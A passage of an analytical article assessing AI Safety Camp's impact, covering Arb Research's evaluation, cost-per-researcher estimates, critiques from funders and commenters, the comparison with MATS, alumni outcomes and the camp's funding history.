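The lead's experience may matter more than either. Demski aside, three of the four people who led the 2025 projects with a paper or an abstract had taken part in an earlier camp. Sohaib Imran, who led the work on Bayes' theorem, had been a team member in 2023. Łukasz Bartoszcze, who led the survey, had co-written the NeurIPS paper on fine-tuning with a group that included two professors from Dalhousie University. Alice Rigg, whose team studied planning, had led a similar project the year before. But at least five of the 18 research projects without a paper also had leads who had been to an earlier camp, so returning to the camp is far from enough to produce a paper.

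## What surveys, career tracking and funders say about the camp

The organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess the camp's impact. The assessment, published in January 2024, deals mainly with what participants did after the camp.

### How many people changed course

Arb Research surveyed participants from every edition, and 24 of them, about 10%, replied. It also looked up the careers of 101 people from editions 4 to 6, which all took place online. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published since, not counting papers from the camp project or its continuation. Arb then removed anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 who plausibly changed course because of the camp.

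In the survey, four of the 24 respondents said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research (another passage says five). Eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, so the evaluators also calculated the rate if the camp had been pivotal for nobody else, which is 4 of 249, or 1.6%. That is too low if the career tracking is right, because it found eight such people in just three editions. The evaluators settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence in that range.

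Eight people is a small number to base a rate on. For 8 of 101, Wilson's method, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 15% and a 70% interval of about 6 to 11%. The 70% interval is almost the same as Arb's range, so Arb's range accounts for chance but hardly at all for the possibility that the evaluators misjudged why those eight people changed course.

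They could easily have misjudged the camp's effect, because they had no comparison group. The camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, and a student with no papers at the time of the camp will often have one two years later anyway. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a much better idea of the difference the camp made.

The assessment also provides little evidence about the research itself. The evaluators did not judge its quality, either during the camp or afterwards, because they thought this too difficult. Their main count leaves out camp projects, so it would include someone who later published one weak paper but not someone who wrote an excellent camp paper and then left the field.

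### What a new researcher costs

To estimate the cost per new researcher, Arb Research assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The table includes the ends of the 95% interval as well as Arb's two rates.

| Share who become new researchers | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (low end of the interval) | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 5% (Arb's low rate) | $12,000 | $60,000 |
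| 10% (Arb's high rate) | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 15% (high end of the interval) | $4,000 | $20,000 |

Arb's assumptions therefore give a range of $6,000 to $60,000, but its summary gives only the two middle results, $12,000 and $30,000, which the organisers repeated when asking for donations. Each middle result combines a favourable assumption with an unfavourable one, so the plausible range is wider. The lowest figures are doubtful because they depend on a camp budget near $60,000, which pays for little beyond getting the projects started. The organisers said that budget would leave no time to support teams during the camp.

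None of these figures includes the participants' time, which matters even though most of them presumably got something out of the camp. A hundred people working 120 hours each put in 12,000 hours, or 1,200 to 2,400 hours per new researcher at Arb's rates.

For comparison, Arb calculated from the LTFF's grants database that the fund paid about $53,000 a year for someone to build their skills and $80,000 for a year of an AI safety researcher's work. Sam Holton, the lead evaluator, tentatively concluded that creating researchers through the camp was slightly more valuable than funding a typical project. That depends on the field being short of researchers, since according to the assessment, more researchers won't advance a field that is short of money. A year later AI Safety Camp wrote that the bottlenecks had shifted to salary funding and managing organisations. If so, Holton's argument was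 weaker by then. Part of the organisers' case in 2025 was that keeping a cheap programme running costs less than restarting it when money returns.

In the online discussion of the assessment, its author also tried to convert the cost into years of research. Ten years of work for $30,000 comes to 333 research years per million dollars. Discounting later years by 20% a year and counting only the half of new entrants he assumed would become scientists reduced this to about 75. A three-year delay before people start would halve that again. Together, these adjustments lower the estimate about ninefold without using any new evidence about the camp.

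### The evaluators' ties to the camp

Kwa objected that the assessment wasn't independent because the camp had commissioned it. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp with friends in its community, and Yagudin is one of the assessment's two authors. Both directors and the organisers could comment on it before publication. The results also present Leech as a typical example of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. There were so few replies that removing his would noticeably lower the share who said this, from four of 24 to three of 23.

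Ellen replied that Leech had deliberately stood back and handed control to Holton, who had no connection with the camp, but Ellen still thought readers should take the report "with a grain of salt" and look for unsound premises. Linsefors said the organisers had wanted an honest evaluation, largely to test their own beliefs. Another commenter doubted that good intentions were enough, because people rarely say strongly negative things in public about whoever is paying them.

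Holton wrote that he had expected nearly all participants to be on their way into the field already, and was surprised by how many clear exceptions he found. Anyone could check the count of 21 against publication records, so it is fairly safe from bias. Narrowing the 21 to 8 was more open to bias because it required judgement about each person.

Linsefors asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them, and said a second report would present the results. In their appeals for the eleventh and twelfth editions, the organisers cite endorsements rather than a second report.

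### What participants valued

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, interviewed participants and mentors in early 2022. The camp did not commission the interviews, and he did not manage to speak to the organisers before publishing *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. He had expected the camp's value to be about 35% signalling (showing future employers what one can do), 25% direct research and 15% learning. After the interviews he put it at 35% testing whether research suits people, 30% signalling and only 15% direct research. These percentages are impressions, but the change in them is informative. Participants told him that the camp was short, that they hadn't been as ambitious as they could have been, and that they wanted to produce something they were proud of.

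Most had already spent one to three years thinking about AI alignment, so they were more likely to have entered the field anyway. Others discovered at the camp that alignment research wasn't for them. Steiner considers this a success, although it looks like a failure if you count only new researchers.

He was surprised by how little participants valued their mentors. Most mentors put in few hours, so the teams made the decisions and the mentors mainly gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. The later switch to less senior research leads may therefore have hurt the teams less than one would expect. But the interviews show only that mentors who are rarely there don't help much, and a good mentor who is there every week might still be useful.

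Ellen agreed with Steiner's weights for the first five editions, but expected direct research to rise to 35% and testing fit to drop to 15% at the camp's next in-person edition, in autumn 2022. The organisers' spreadsheet lists one paper and one post from that edition, so the change he expected isn't visible in the output.

### Whether the projects got worse

Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the LTFF, apparently before the 2023 edition, and recommended against funding it. He looked mostly at the research leads and their teams, and was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the few he liked. He still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but he found the new leads significantly worse. Unlike Arb, he was therefore unwilling to rely on the camp's past results.

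Arb's career tracking covers editions 4 to 6, which ran before the organisers adopted the research-lead design in 2023. This is a serious objection to using Arb's figures today, because it makes sense to judge the programme by its leads when they bring their own projects.

Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion. The camp accepts every project that meets a minimum standard, so she expects any given reader to dislike most of them, and readers to disagree about which are good. That explains why Habryka liked so few projects, but not why he had liked earlier camps better. She suggested that the new format had made him focus more on individual projects, and noted that his change of mind coincided with a sharp fall in funding for the whole field. Bushnaq, who attended in 2022 when established researchers proposed the projects, glanced through the 2024 list and thought it no worse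 on average.

Habryka was also judging plans, which can be a poor guide to how projects turn out. According to AI Safety Camp, a 2023 project on policy for high-risk AI later received $594,000 from four funders, including Open Philanthropy. It may have been one of the few he liked. Even so, one project on that scale could justify a cheap programme even if most of the others produce little.

Kwa worried instead about who was choosing the projects. Ellen had shared another writer's arguments that advanced AI cannot be kept safe, and Kwa was 90% sure they were crankery. He granted that Ellen might have contributed a great deal to the camp's success, but doubted that Ellen could tell good research from bad. Ellen admitted that some of the posts were too unpolished to share, but said critics were dismissing the argument without working through it. Other funders took the subject more seriously,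 and Ellen's project on whether advanced AI can be controlled received $305,000.

At the time, Linsefors could answer that she and Ellen accepted projects separately and that most were hers. She has since stopped organising because she was tired of it, and Robert Kralisch now handles the research projects. AI Safety Camp reports that he accepted 19 of 31 proposals for the 2026 edition, while Ellen's projects on stopping or pausing AI doubled to 10. Ellen's share has grown from about a sixth to a third, but Kwa's worry hardly applies to the rest.

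Some of the camp's supporters want higher standards too. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project, said newcomers can't be expected to judge which directions are worthwhile. Linsefors replied that every project already needs a plausible account of how it would help. For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp plans to evaluate applicants' research assumptions more rigorously. This could help with publication, since a wrong assumption is much easier to fix in November than in March.

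### The comparison with MATS

MATS is a selective, full-time programme in which established researchers mentor the participants. Kwa argued in 2024 that MATS had become more prestigious than the camp, and that the best people would choose MATS, similar programmes or jobs at the leading AI companies instead. He also thought that a few researchers account for most of the impact in the field. If so, the number of new researchers is a poor measure, and it would be better to add up the value of what they produce.

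Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants are less talented on average. But she argued that concluding only MATS is worth running requires believing both that only top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. She was unsure about the first and thought the second absurd. Some people attend the camp and get into MATS later, which suggests that the camp reaches people before MATS can recognise them. The camp is also open to people who can't leave a job for three months, and to leads who would never be invited to mentor at MATS. Tristan Williams, who led a 2024 project, thought he probably lacked the experience to lead one at SPAR.

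The camp is also far cheaper than MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, a 2022 participant who went on to co-found Apollo Research, found MATS more useful for himself but guessed that the camp costs about a fiftieth as much. The organisers put their cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed about $50,000 for MATS, which would make the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper. At that price, even if every MATS participant became a researcher who otherwise wouldn't have, MATS would spend $50,000 per new researcher, close to the top of Arb's range for the camp.

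This doesn't answer Kwa, though, because it assumes all researchers are equally valuable. If one MATS graduate does as much good as ten from the camp, MATS could be better value for money. Linsefors accepted that a lack of very successful alumni would count heavily against the camp. The camp does have some, but it's hard to know how they would have done without it.

### What alumni say

Arb Research named Bushnaq as apparently the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Among the participants whose careers it tracked, it highlighted Fabien Roger, by then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, at the research group EleutherAI. In January 2025 AI Safety Camp reported that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations. Its list labels only 29 entries as jobs, so the 43 must also include some founders, internships or fellowships.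 The organisers trace only three organisations, including Arb, to conversations at the camp. They also consider jobs at OpenAI harmful, so by their own standards the job total isn't purely a measure of success.

Some alumni have estimated how the camp affected their careers. Bushnaq thinks that without it he would have found work in AI safety at least a year later, and possibly never. Ariel Gil, whose camp project became the AI Standards Lab, also estimates a delay of at least a year, and JJ Hepburn, who later helped run the camp, estimates at least 18 months. They posted these estimates on the camp's fundraising page, where unhappy alumni had little reason to comment. Linsefors has mentioned one participant who regretted joining because the time would have been better spent learning other things.

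Even if these estimates are right, bringing a career forward by a year or so is worth much less than creating one. It may still be a good use of a few thousand dollars, but someone also has to pay the person's salary for the extra year.

The alumni's accounts are more convincing when they describe how the camp helped. Marcel Mir joined the 2024 edition soon after a law degree and worked on how AI companies could disclose their training data under EU law. His team submitted its proposal to a European Commission consultation, and he was soon to start a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. The project gave him relevant experience and something to show an employer, even though it didn't produce a paper. In Arb's survey, 14 of 20 people had listed their camp work on later applications, though only two thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job.

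### Funding since 2022

AI Safety Camp reports that it had received $600,000 by July 2022, including $290,000 from the Future Fund. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had financed that fund, and both collapsed that November. In January 2024 the camp warned that its ninth edition, already running without funds, might be its last. Donors then gave $65,500 through the crowdfunding site Manifund, and the tenth edition went ahead. For the eleventh, the organisers asked Manifund donors for up to $300,000 and raised $45,115.

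In 2025 a former participant who had founded an AI safety group in Hungary offered reasons why such a popular programme struggled to raise money. He thought that Ellen's public positions put funders off, that the bar for leads was too low, that stipends inflated the budget, and that donors couldn't support research without also supporting campaigns. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the leaders' involvement in protests had not affected its decision not to fund the camp.

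He also warned donors against copying one another. Austin Chen gave $1,000 but hesitated to give more, partly because he couldn't see why other funders weren't interested. If many donors reason like this, many refusals may reflect only one or two independent judgements.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much a funding recommendation depends on who evaluates the programme. Of the fund's three groups of evaluators, the main one recommended $289,000 for MATS and nothing for the camp, while a three-person group recommended $200,000 for the camp and nothing for MATS. Those three included Zvi Mowshowitz, who had publicly praised the camp, and Nell Watson, who had run projects there. A group that recommended nothing for a programme didn't necessarily think badly of it, and may have preferred to spend its money elsewhere or expected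 others to pay.

Of the $200,000, $110,000 was a promise to match other donations. By then the organisers were letting donors choose which kind of project to support, although Ellen had earlier worried that this would split the camp into factions. Donors gave $15,000 of the first $20,000 to the projects on stopping or pausing AI and the other $5,000 without conditions, so none of it was specifically for research.

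The twelfth edition needs $126,000 for basic costs. In January 2026, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked Manifund donors for at least $20,000 by 6 March, and had no pledges at that point. When AI Safety Camp posted a later version of the appeal, $50,000 of the $110,000 match remained, so donors had given $60,000, which the match doubled to $120,000. The organisers had set aside some of the matched money for the eleventh edition, so by the spring the twelfth had part of its basic budget but probably not all of it.
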